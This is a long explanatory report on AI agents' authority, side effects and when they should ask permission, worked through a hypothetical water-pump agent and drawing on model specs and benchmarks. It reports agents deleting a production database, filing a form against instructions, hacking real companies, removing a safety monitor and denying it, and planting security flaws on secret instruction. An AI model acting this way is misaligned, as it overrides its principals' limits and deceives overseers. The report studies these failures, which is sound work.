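Suppose the distributor responds to the full restart by cutting off a few streets, and the pumps keep running. The agent's own prospects hardly change, so the penalty is close to zero, although hundreds of people have lost power. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise earlier methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent also receives a reward based on how well others can expect to do once it has finished. In simplified form, it maximises

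α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (others' expected future reward)

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else. Suppose the full restart scores 6 for the agent and −10 for the residents, while restarting at 3 MW scores 5 for the agent and 0 for the residents. With α₁ at 1, the agent chooses 3 MW whenever α₂ is above 0.1. Other versions of the formula count only the worst-off party, or penalise harm to others without rewarding help.

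The designer has to supply estimates of what the others value. The 2019 paper *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* avoids this by projecting some of the agent's own rewards onto others, which works only if they want similar things. A considerate agent also has no built-in reason to respect the distributor's authority. Closing the tie switch lowers the load on the feeder and keeps the reservoir full, so an agent that valued everyone's interests but didn't know about the repair crew would probably close it.

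### What became of side-effect penalties

Some people doubted early on that this research would achieve much. The post *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, who called such work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of AI alignment when explaining a grant to a researcher in the field. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents, for example with simulated tools that reveal risky actions without real consequences.

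The penalty formula has survived in a different role. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limitations of attainable utility preservation. It requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several reviewers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each step, λ changes by

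η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system therefore becomes more cautious after each harmful action and gradually relaxes after safe ones.

In one experiment, a coding agent proposed three solutions to each of 300 software problems, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but accepted a flaw in 55.0%. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the system accepted flaws in 5.0% and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the default, a minimal attempt with no planted flaw, would have solved 12.0%, so the system lost most of the benefit of the better solutions.

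Overman and Bayati caution that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suitable for rare catastrophes. A 5% target for feeder overloads would allow about 18 evenings with overloads a year. The method also needs a safe default. For the pump agent at 6 pm, that would have to be slowing the pumps rather than doing nothing.

In their code experiment, Choudhury and colleagues tried penalising agents for harming the absent team. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also did fewer favours. Telling agents afterwards which edit had broken the other team's service worked slightly better, reducing the share to 20.7% without making them less helpful. The distributor could similarly tell the water utility each morning which pump commands had pushed the feeder towards its limit. This wouldn't undo the first overload, so it could supplement the 3 MW limit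 but not replace it.

### Effects that no single agent can see

Now suppose that two other large customers on the feeder also have agents, and electricity becomes cheaper at 8 pm. The feeder is carrying 19 MW. Each of the three agents sees 1 MW of spare capacity, simulates using it, and gets a total of 20 MW, exactly the feeder's limit. All three go ahead at once, and the feeder reaches 22 MW, even though each agent acted within its scope, used correct readings and passed every check.

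The pump limit that depends on the feeder's current load would allow this. The fixed limit would prevent it if the distributor also gave the other customers fixed shares and all the shares totaled no more than 20 MW. Some capacity would then go unused whenever a customer didn't need its full share. Only the distributor can set these shares, because no single customer knows what the others plan to do.

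*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes similar effects in electricity markets, where agents trade for households, power companies and groups of small producers. In one scenario, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy. The price rises, other agents treat the rise as a reason to buy, and news of it attracts still more buyers. The price stops reflecting the cost of generating power and eventually collapses. In another scenario, one company's agent raises its price slightly and a competitor's agent learns that it earns more by following. Prices climb as they would under an illegal cartel, but without any agreement. Examining either agent alone would show only a program responding sensibly to the market.

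These are scenarios rather than experimental results, and Darius and colleagues note that agents that trade against the trend can dampen such swings. They also cite some evidence for the underlying mechanisms. One study found herding among participants in energy markets during oil-price crises, and a simulation of competing electric-car charging stations produced moderate tacit collusion.

The controls available depend on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. If the water utility ran all three agents on the feeder, it could coordinate their restarts itself. With three separate customers, the connection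 agreements have to set out how the restarts are coordinated. In an electricity market, which may have thousands of participants, a water utility can't prevent a price spiral by checking its own agent, however thoroughly. Preventing one is a task for the market's operator or regulator, who can see all the trades and change the rules for everyone.

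## When should the agent ask, whom, and what may it do while waiting?

A permission checker can stop the pump agent from closing the tie switch, but if the switch needs to be closed, the agent has to ask someone who is entitled to close it. Asking takes up people's time and delays the work, and the feeder and the reservoir have to stay safe until an answer comes.

### What developers tell their models

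OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and its user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop for approval. A product's design can set the scope, for instance through a setting that lets a coding assistant apply its changes automatically, or the agent can propose one. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings.

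Once the scope is settled, "no exceptions apply", even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. An agent that could get a substantially better result with a broader scope had to tell the user and seek approval. That situation is much like the pump agent's. Its calculations favour the switch, so under this rule it should send a message before acting.

OpenAI also recommended recording the scope in fixed fields so that software could enforce and audit it. With OpenAI's field names, a record for the pump agent might look like this:

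```
allowed_tools:       set_pump_power, read_reservoir_level,
                     read_feeder_load, message_distributor
tool_constraints:    pumps 1 to 5 only; total of 3 MW from
                     18:00 to 21:00, 4 MW at other times
latest_time:         06:00 tomorrow
max_cost:            $500 of extra electricity
additional_details:  ask the shift operator before letting
                     the reservoir fall below 50%
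```

Unlike the permission policy described earlier, this record includes a deadline, a cost limit and a decision that the agent must leave to a person. At the deadline, the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. If it hands part of the work to another agent, the same limits apply to that agent.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment where their instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The ranking of instructions stayed much the same. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level rule.

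OpenAI's Model Spec moved its rule on limiting side effects from root level to user level. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) ("OpenAI revises its Model Spec"), a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm others more than social norms accept. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move, though he also reports an AI model's answer that it made no practical difference.

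A water utility can reasonably accept side effects on its own reservoir, but its permission could also affect neighbours such as the electricity distributor, which isn't part of the conversation. If the utility explicitly told its agent to ignore the feeder's rating, the distributor would have to rely on other rules for protection, such as the root-level ones against breaking the law.

Two additions help the distributor. A new root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, and to raise any disagreement through legitimate channels. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so the pump agent couldn't ask another agent with broader access to close the switch.

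Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement and less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to fix a bug. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" any other bugs it notices. Claude can object to the way the user wants the bug fixed, but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within the scope its principals have authorised and to pause before irreversible steps.

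The shared maintenance account is a bug of this kind. The pump agent should report that the account can operate the distributor's switch, and let people decide what to do about it. If the agent disabled the account on its own, it might lock out an engineer who needed it that night.

Askell and colleagues also distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. The distributor is a third party, so it can't direct the agent, but the agent still has to consider how an overload would affect the distributor.

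These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, but the models don't always do it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed, a week before the October revision, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

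### When a question is worth its cost

In the earlier calculation, closing the switch instead of halving the pumps gained g = $2,000 if the other line was free and lost L = $1,000,000 if a crew was there, which had probability p. Now suppose that asking the distributor costs c = $200 in staff time, and that the control room knows whether the line is free. If it is, the distributor closes the switch. If not, the agent halves its pumps. Asking then brings on average

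(1 − p) × g − c

Closing the switch without asking brings (1 − p) × g − p × L. Asking is therefore better when p × L is greater than c, or

p > c/L = 200/1,000,000 = 0.02%

Crews need to spend only two hours a year on the line for the chance to exceed this.

| Chance of a crew | Close the switch unasked | Ask first | Halve the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,900 | $1,800 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $998 | $1,798 | $0 |
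| 1% | −$8,020 | $1,780 | $0 |
| 95% | −$949,900 | −$100 | $0 |

Once the chance of a crew exceeds 90%, the agent should halve the pumps without asking, because the answer will almost certainly be no. Below 0.02%, the calculation favours closing the switch without asking, but this saves at most $200, the cost of the question, which is very little to gain by acting without authority.

Acting without asking has a larger advantage if the owner is slow to respond. Suppose the distributor closes the switch at 7:30 pm, halfway through the peak. The agent has been running its pumps at half power since 6 pm, so it gets only half of the $2,000. Asking now beats acting only if the chance of a crew is above about 0.12%. If the answer never comes, the agent has spent $200 and still has to choose between closing the switch and using its own pumps. Closing the switch is better only if the chance of a crew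 is below 0.2%. The evening peak is predictable, so the agent can avoid most of this loss by asking early.

The owner may also be badly informed. Let e be the chance that the control room declares the line free when a crew is on it, and suppose it never makes the opposite mistake. Asking then brings

(1 − p) × g − p × e × L − c

and beats acting when p is above c/((1 − e) × L). If the control room overlooks half of the crews, the threshold only doubles, to 0.04%. If it says yes to everything, the question provides no information at all.

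Even a fairly reliable yes may not be enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a crew is on the line, and the control room overlooks one crew in ten. After a yes, the chance is still about 0.5%, above the 0.2% at which closing the switch stops being worthwhile. The agent should then keep its pumps slowed and ask the control room to confirm with the crews directly.

To use the switch, the agent needs both permission and reliable information about the line, and the distributor is the only party likely to have both. A crew's foreman may know better than anyone whether the line is free but can't authorise the use of the switch, and authorisation from a control room with poor records doesn't make using it safe.

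### What should prompt a question

The agent can't estimate all these quantities before every pump command, so its designers need simpler triggers for asking. One is the agent's doubt about its authority, but an agent that has wrongly concluded that it may use the switch won't be in doubt. The designers should therefore also make the agent ask based on facts that software can look up, such as whether the asset register lists another company as the equipment's owner.

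An agent can have good reason to ask before taking an irreversible step, even within its own system. If the utility let the agent drain part of the reservoir for cleaning, nobody could put the water back before the evening peak, so the agent should confirm the date first. Sometimes a reversible alternative makes asking less urgent. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for old promotional e-mails to be deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead. OpenAI prefers steps that the agent can reverse by itself to ones that the user would have to reverse.

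The agent should ask before taking an action whose effects on others would exceed the limits that the owners have agreed. If the connection agreement allows 3 MW, for example, the agent can restart the pumps at 3 MW at 8 pm without asking, but it should ask before restarting them at 3.2 MW.

The agent should also ask when something changes in a routine task. In an example from the 2026 Model Spec, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. Similarly, the pump agent might receive an e-mail giving the feeder a new rating of 24 MW. The e-mail could be correct, but it could also contain a typing error or be an attack. If the agent accepted the new rating, it could run the pumps at full power all evening.

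### Whom to ask

The water utility's shift operator can decide how low the reservoir may go and how much to spend on electricity. Only the distributor can decide whether to close the switch, so the shift operator's approval wouldn't be enough, even if the operator had used the maintenance account for years.

The pump agent needs authority even to write to the distributor. The 2025 Model Spec counts sending e-mails as a side effect. In its example of a user having difficulties with a colleague, the assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague but must never contact them on its own initiative. The pump agent may write to the distributor because its policy includes the `message_distributor` command. Without that command, it would have to ask the shift operator to contact the distributor.

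The reply raises a similar problem. Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, text that arrives through a tool has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. This protects the agent from planted commands, but a genuine instruction from the control room to stay at half power until 10 pm would not bind the agent either. The water utility therefore has to specify in advance which of the distributor's instructions the agent should follow and how to tell that they are genuine. For example, it might let the control room lower the pumps' power at any time but require the shift operator's consent to raise it above 4 MW.

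### The pump agent's message

With the reservoir at 70%, the agent could send this message half an hour before the peak:

```
To:        Electricity distributor, control room
Copy:      Water utility, shift operator
Sent:      17:30          Reply requested by: 17:50
Subject:   Feeder F1 forecast to exceed its rating at 18:00

This is the AI agent that runs the water utility's pumps
1 to 5 on feeder F1.

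F1 is rated for 20 MW but is forecast to carry 21 MW from 18:00 to 21:00. The pumps draw 4 MW of that load.

Can you close the tie switch from 18:00 to 21:00, to move 3 MW to the other line? Please reply "yes" with a time, or "no".

NOT KNOWN TO THE AGENT. Whether anyone is working on the
other line, and how much spare capacity it has.

UNTIL YOU REPLY

The pumps will drop to 2 MW at 18:00, which should keep F1 at 19 MW. The reservoir is at 70% and would fall to about 61% by 21:00, still above its 50% minimum.

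The agent will not operate the switch. If you do not reply,
the pumps will stay at 2 MW until 21:00.

To change this plan or stop the agent, call the water
utility's shift operator on extension 214.
```

In its message, the agent asks the distributor to close the switch rather than asking for permission to close it. That way, the control room knows the state of its own network and can do its usual safety checks. The agent also lists what it doesn't know, because a dispatcher might otherwise assume it had already checked for crews.

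Slowing the pumps keeps both systems safe while the agent waits. A holding action like this should be within the agent's authority, be easy to reverse and leave the owner free to give either answer. It also has to last long enough for the owner to answer. With the pumps at half power, the reservoir loses 3 points an hour and has 20 to spare, so the agent can wait more than six hours, twice the length of the peak.

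If the distributor replies "yes, at 18:10", the agent should check the feeder's load before speeding up its pumps. With the pumps at 2 MW, closing the switch should lower the load from 19 MW to 16 MW. If the load stays at 19 MW, the switch is probably still open, and returning the pumps to full power would overload the feeder.

The agent should report the problem with the maintenance account in a separate message, because a dispatcher with twenty minutes to decide about a switch shouldn't also have to sort out a password.

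### How published designs handle questions

Several of the systems described earlier can also refer decisions to a person, but they differ in what prompts a question and who answers it.

| Design | What prompts a question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 scope rule | The task needs a broader scope or would benefit greatly from one | The original user or developer |
| Progent | A new policy would allow something the old one didn't | A person, or a rule set up beforehand |
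| MiniScope | The plan needs a permission the user hasn't granted | The user |
| TwinGridShield | A simulation predicts that a command would break a limit | A human operator or a separately certified controller |
| The Agent Access Model | The agent needs more access than its task allows | Whoever can authorise a new task |

TwinGridShield's list of broken limits helps the person answering, but TwinGridShield refers a decision to that person only after the agent has proposed something unsafe. OpenAI's rule requires the agent to ask as soon as it sees that a broader scope would help. This leaves more time for an answer but depends on the agent recognising where its scope ends.

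MiniScope's option to allow access "always" would be dangerous for the tie switch, because an approval given while the line was free would still apply if a crew went out to work on it the next day. Approvals for shared equipment should expire, as they do in the Agent Access Model.

Under these designs, the pump agent would mostly send its question to somebody at the water utility. The two companies would have to add the route to the distributor themselves.

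### When people approve everything

Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that they were careless. Users would accept 93% if 7% of the requests were bad and they refused exactly those, or if they refused 7% at random without reading any. To tell these cases apart, the company would need to know how many of the bad requests users refused.

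Asking too often is still risky because people tend to stop reading prompts they nearly always approve. The 2025 Model Spec warned that a scope so narrow that the user must repeatedly confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

Asking can become worthless if the person asked approves requests out of habit. Suppose a tired dispatcher approves nine out of ten requests that should be refused, so e is 0.9 in the formula above. Asking is then better than closing the switch only if the chance of a crew is above 0.2%, but at that level halving the pumps is better than asking. Asking is therefore no longer the best option, whatever the chance of a crew.

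The most direct remedy is to ask less often. If the pump agent made ten changes an hour and requested approval for each, the shift operator would receive 80 requests in an eight-hour shift. With a standing limit of 3 MW during the peak, the agent needs to ask only to exceed it, which might happen a few times a month. The operator then has a reason to read each request. Progent also keeps requests rare by asking only about expansions.

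Anthropic's own remedy is a mode in which a second model checks each action, so that users see fewer prompts. This works for routine commands, but neither model can grant authority over the distributor's switch. The distributor could also test its dispatchers occasionally with a request they ought to refuse, as long as approving it would have no effect. The results would measure e directly, unlike an approval rate.

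### The reservoir at 51% and no reply

Now suppose it is 6 pm, the reservoir is at 51% and the distributor hasn't answered the 5:30 message. With the pumps at half power, the reservoir would reach its floor in only twenty minutes. The agent can instead run them at 3 MW, which lowers the reservoir by about 1.5 points an hour. This brings the feeder exactly to its rating, with no margin for a faulty sensor, but it gives the agent forty minutes to try the distributor's emergency number, the shift operator and the utility's duty manager.

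The agent should also ask the shift operator whether the reservoir may fall to 46.5% by 9 pm, the level it would reach at 3 MW. The 50% floor is the water utility's own limit, so the utility can relax it, subject to any legal minimum, but it can't relax the feeder's rating. If the floor includes a spare margin, the operator might agree at once. If the town needs that water for fighting fires, the operator might restrict other uses instead. Either way, the utility would be deciding about its own system and wouldn't need the distributor's answer.

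If nobody at either company answers, the agent must follow whatever rule its principal gave it. Under a strict ban, like OpenAI's 2025 rule, it would never be allowed to operate the switch. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they think firm rules make sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may be unreliable or when flexibility would invite manipulation. The tie switch meets all three conditions, because a wrong decision could kill someone, the agent can't see the crew, and an attacker who knew about an emergency exception could exploit it by faking a low reservoir reading.

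However, if keeping the pumps at full power is worth $250,000 and the chance of a crew is 1%, closing the switch is worth about $237,500 more on average than halving the pumps. On most such evenings, no crew would be on the line, and the ban would leave the town short of water unnecessarily.

This estimate assumes that a crew is no more likely to be on the line when the distributor doesn't answer. But a control room may fail to answer because it is dealing with a fault, which is also when crews are most likely to be out. Suppose a crew is on the line on 2% of evenings, and the control room misses a message on 30% of those evenings and 2% of the others. After a missed message, the chance of a crew is about 23%, which is above the 20% at which closing the switch stops being worthwhile, even with $250,000 at stake. These numbers are invented, but an agent that ignored the silence would underestimate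 the danger.

A ban also doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. The 2025 Model Spec told models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That works for an assistant asked to write an e-mail, but doing nothing at 6 pm would overload the feeder. For equipment that is already running, the utility has to specify a safe default state, such as 3 MW.

The distributor could instead approve the use of the switch in advance, under conditions that software can check, as grid operators do with automatic load shedding. For example, the agent could request the switching playbook described earlier if the reservoir is below 52% and the control room has not replied for fifteen minutes. The distributor's software would then close the switch if the distributor's own system shows no work permit on the other line and at least 3 MW of spare capacity.

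Advance approval lets people who know the network set the conditions and test them before an emergency. It also keeps the agent within its scope, so nobody has to excuse a breach afterwards. But it covers only the emergencies that people have foreseen, and it fails if the data are wrong. For example, it would not protect a crew that started work before anyone entered its permit.

A narrow necessity exception would cover unforeseen emergencies. The legal doctrine of agency of necessity makes a similar exception for people. The traditional example is a ship's captain who sells a cargo rotting in a distant port when he has no way to reach its owner. The captain must act in good faith for the owner's benefit, and the sale must be reasonably necessary. In the English case *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed load of tomatoes that were going bad. It had to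 compensate the owner because it could have asked him first and didn't.

The pump agent meets the condition about communication if it has tried every route. But the distributor never put the agent in charge of the switch, whereas the captain has charge of the cargo. The agent would also be acting mainly for the water utility's benefit, not the distributor's. A closer precedent is the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), in which a ship's crew kept it tied to another owner's dock during a violent storm. The court accepted that this was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage, a remedy that works reasonably well for a dock but can't undo the death of a repair worker.

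The best argument for a necessity exception is that no list of approved actions can cover everything. If the agent could see that operating a switch was the only way to keep a hospital supplied, and had good evidence that no one was on the line, most people would want it to act. But the agent itself would have to judge whether those conditions hold, when it has a strong reason to conclude that they do and nobody is available to correct it. A captain makes such a decision perhaps once in a career, while copies of one model, all with the same flaws, might face it in hundreds of towns.

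For present agents, the safest combination seems to be approving actions for foreseeable emergencies in advance and banning everything else. People could still make exceptions, since an engineer with authority could close the switch and answer for it afterwards. Under this rule, the town will occasionally go short of water when closing the switch would have been safe. But a necessity exception would do little to prevent this if the water utility has removed the agent's access to the maintenance account, as it should. The two companies therefore need to agree on the emergency conditions before the first evening when the reservoir starts at 51%.

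## How often do AI agents exceed their authority?

An agent with access to something outside its authority might never use that access. Evidence of how often agents do use it comes from incidents on real systems and experiments on simulated ones.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had told it to delete a database. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on behalf of Railway, the hosting company, the agent was fixing something unrelated and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found a token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The Daily WTF quotes Crane as writing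 that PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove web domains. But the token gave access to everything in the account, much as the shared maintenance account does for the pump agent, and Railway's system carried out the command at once. Railway recovered the data and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had submitted a US federal form against their instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The disclosed incidents arose in tests and internal use, and the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The PocketOS agent had to infer that nobody wanted the database deleted, whereas the agents that submitted the form did so despite an explicit instruction.

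According to Tsipursky's *Enterprise AI Agents Need Authority Maps Before They Get More Tools*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents it was testing had broken into another technology company, Hugging Face. Tsipursky adds that outside investigators found the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

### What incidents can't show about rates

These incidents show that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which similar agents stayed within their authority. The incidents became public because something broke or a company looked for them and chose to report them. If the PocketOS agent had used the same token only to read a list of databases, the founder might never have known.

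Anthropic has published one count that includes runs without incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude might be asked, for example, to attack a made-up company's internal systems. In six of those runs, Claude hacked into real companies, three in total (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic says it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

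Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But most of the other runs probably gave Claude no way to reach a real company, so this figure mixes two quantities:

overall rate = (share of runs with an opportunity) × (share of opportunities taken)

For example, if only 60 runs had been connected to the internet, Claude would have taken one opportunity in ten, but the rate across all runs would still be one in 23,500.

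Such counts can also miss cases. SecurityWeek reports a fourth incident, found in transcripts that the first review had missed. In that run, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning and considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1%, so it had little reason to stop and ask.

Surveys of organisations can make overstepping seem more common than it is. Cross reports that nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed by the company Salt Security confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. This is compatible with a very low rate per run. If an agent oversteps in one run in a thousand, an organisation that carries out 700 runs a year has about a 50% chance of at least one unauthorised action.

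Experiments build an opportunity into every run and record what the agent does with it, so they measure the second quantity in the formula.

### Ordinary pressures on the agent

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each case, they wrote down the user's request, what would count as finishing it, and which actions lay outside it. They then created 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

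In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult an online forum. The request doesn't cover posting on the forum from the user's account. One agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. A test that scored only the result would have counted this run as a success.

The simulated computer doesn't block the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without it. A language model plays the user. It replies only when the agent contacts it, and it refuses any unauthorised action the agent proposes.

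Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop). They ran every task once in each of the 24 combinations, and the agent overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol combination to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

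Agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3% of runs) as at high effort (19.1%). The harness sometimes made a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the three harnesses and 18.9% in the third, so a water utility that buys a model in one product can't rely on a rate measured for the same model in another.

The two tasks in each of 87 pairs put different kinds of pressure on the agent. One task included a planted malicious instruction or forged approval, while the other included an ordinary pressure, such as an outdated instruction or a permitted procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), and this was true of all four models.

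This may be because a planted command can look suspicious, while a shortcut such as the tie switch just looks like an efficient way to do the job. A message from a stormy week telling the pump agent to keep the reservoir full no matter what would be an outdated instruction if it stayed in the agent's memory after the storm. Tests that use only attackers, like those of Progent described earlier, leave out these pressures.

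Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

This doesn't establish that asking prevents breaches, because an agent that notices it is near a boundary may be both more likely to ask and less likely to go further. The simulated user also answered reliably, unlike the tired dispatcher in the previous section, who approves nine out of ten bad requests. Even when the agent consulted the user, it overstepped in about one in seven runs.

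### When the only way to finish is forbidden

With the reservoir at 51% and nobody answering, the pump agent may have no way to reach its goal within its authority. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks with this structure. Each is a simulated security test in which a client asks the agent to check whether a weakness exposes a secret code, but forbids every action that would reveal the code.

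In one task, the agent has an ordinary employee's account at a helpdesk and must find out whether that account can read a restricted support ticket. The permitted attempt fails. The agent can discover an internal function that would make the employee the ticket's owner, but its instructions forbid changing a ticket's owner. An agent that respects its scope stops after the permitted attempt.

Eight models each attempted every task three times without limits, three times with casually worded limits and three times with the same limits worded formally. An agent that submitted the code in a run with limits had certainly overstepped them. For the other runs with limits, another language model checked the record of the agent's actions for forbidden ones.

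The share of these runs that stayed within scope ranged from 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking. Trinity solved only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits, so it may often have failed to reach the boundary. But a more capable model can also stay within scope more often. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of the tasks without limits, against 71.1% for Sonnet 4.6, and stayed within scope in 70.0% of runs, about twice Sonnet's rate.

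In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code through a forbidden action but didn't hand it in. Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and then search for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns. Changing course afterwards is of limited use with physical equipment. If the pump agent closed the tie switch and opened it again a minute later, it would already have put a crew in danger.

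The formal wording, which listed what was in and out of scope like a contract, made no significant difference overall. The water utility therefore can't expect to improve the agent's behaviour much by rewriting its instructions in that style.

Caldwell and colleagues call their breach rates an upper bound for situations where the agent could also reach its goal by permitted means. They also note that searching for a secret code resembles a hacking contest. A model that suspected it was in a test might be more careful, or might treat the limits as part of a game.

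### When a shortcut is easier than the permitted route

With the reservoir at 70%, the pump agent can protect the feeder by slowing its own pumps, so the tie switch is attractive but unnecessary. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines situations like this. Each of the 648 tasks in its Authorization Drift Benchmark has a permitted route that takes some effort and several tempting shortcuts that the agent has no authority to take.

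For example, a user asks for a follow-up e-mail to a customer and supplies the contact record. That record is enough to write the e-mail, but some agents also search the customer's private history and a manager's mailbox to add detail. No attacker is involved. A tool's result may include a remark that makes the next step seem natural, but not an instruction to take it.

The researchers tested 13 models and collected 25,207 trajectories. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped most often, in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92.3% of tasks and overstepped in 57.1% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 26.9% of tasks and overstepped in 2.9% of runs.

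Overstepping was usually avoidable. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models finished at least one run without taking a shortcut. However, a person audited 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some of the breaches may have come from tasks with no good permitted route.

The most common breach was collecting data that the task didn't require, typically in the first half of a run. Later in the run, agents were more likely to extend the task or keep working after they should have stopped. The pump agent could make the first kind of mistake while trying to avoid an accident, by searching the distributor's staff rota to find out whether a crew was on the line. It has no authority to read those records and should ask the control room instead.

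The breaches also tended to recur. Cao and colleagues ran the tasks four times. On tasks where a model had overstepped at least once, the three models that overstepped most did so in about 83% to 86% of their runs. An average rate can therefore be misleading for the pump agent. An agent that closes the tie switch on 10% of evenings may do so at random, or it may do so on nearly every hot evening and no others, in which case a week of tests in cool weather would not detect the problem.

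When the work was split between a planner and an executor, one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, overstepped in 8% of runs instead of 61%. But among the runs where it didn't overstep, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the improvement came from runs in which the agent didn't finish it.

Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They had two models attempt each candidate task four times and kept the task only if at least two of the eight runs took a planned shortcut. One of those two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all 13, perhaps partly because its own runs had helped determine which tasks were kept.

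### After a tool fails

The pump agent may also turn to broader access because its usual tools stop working. If it tries to slow pump 3 and gets a connection error, it could try again, slow another pump, or log in through the maintenance account, which might get around the fault.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this kind of choice in 544 simulated scenarios called ToolPrivBench. Each scenario gives the agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have narrow permissions and three have broader ones, such as administrator rights or access to a whole workspace when the user only wants to check a calendar. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, then recorded whether the agent used a broad tool within five turns, before trying all three narrow ones.

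All six tools were authorised, so this experiment measures departures from least privilege, not overstepping in the strict sense. It is still relevant to authority because an agent that chooses the broadest tool available relies on its owner to have withheld every tool it shouldn't use, which PocketOS had not done.

Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

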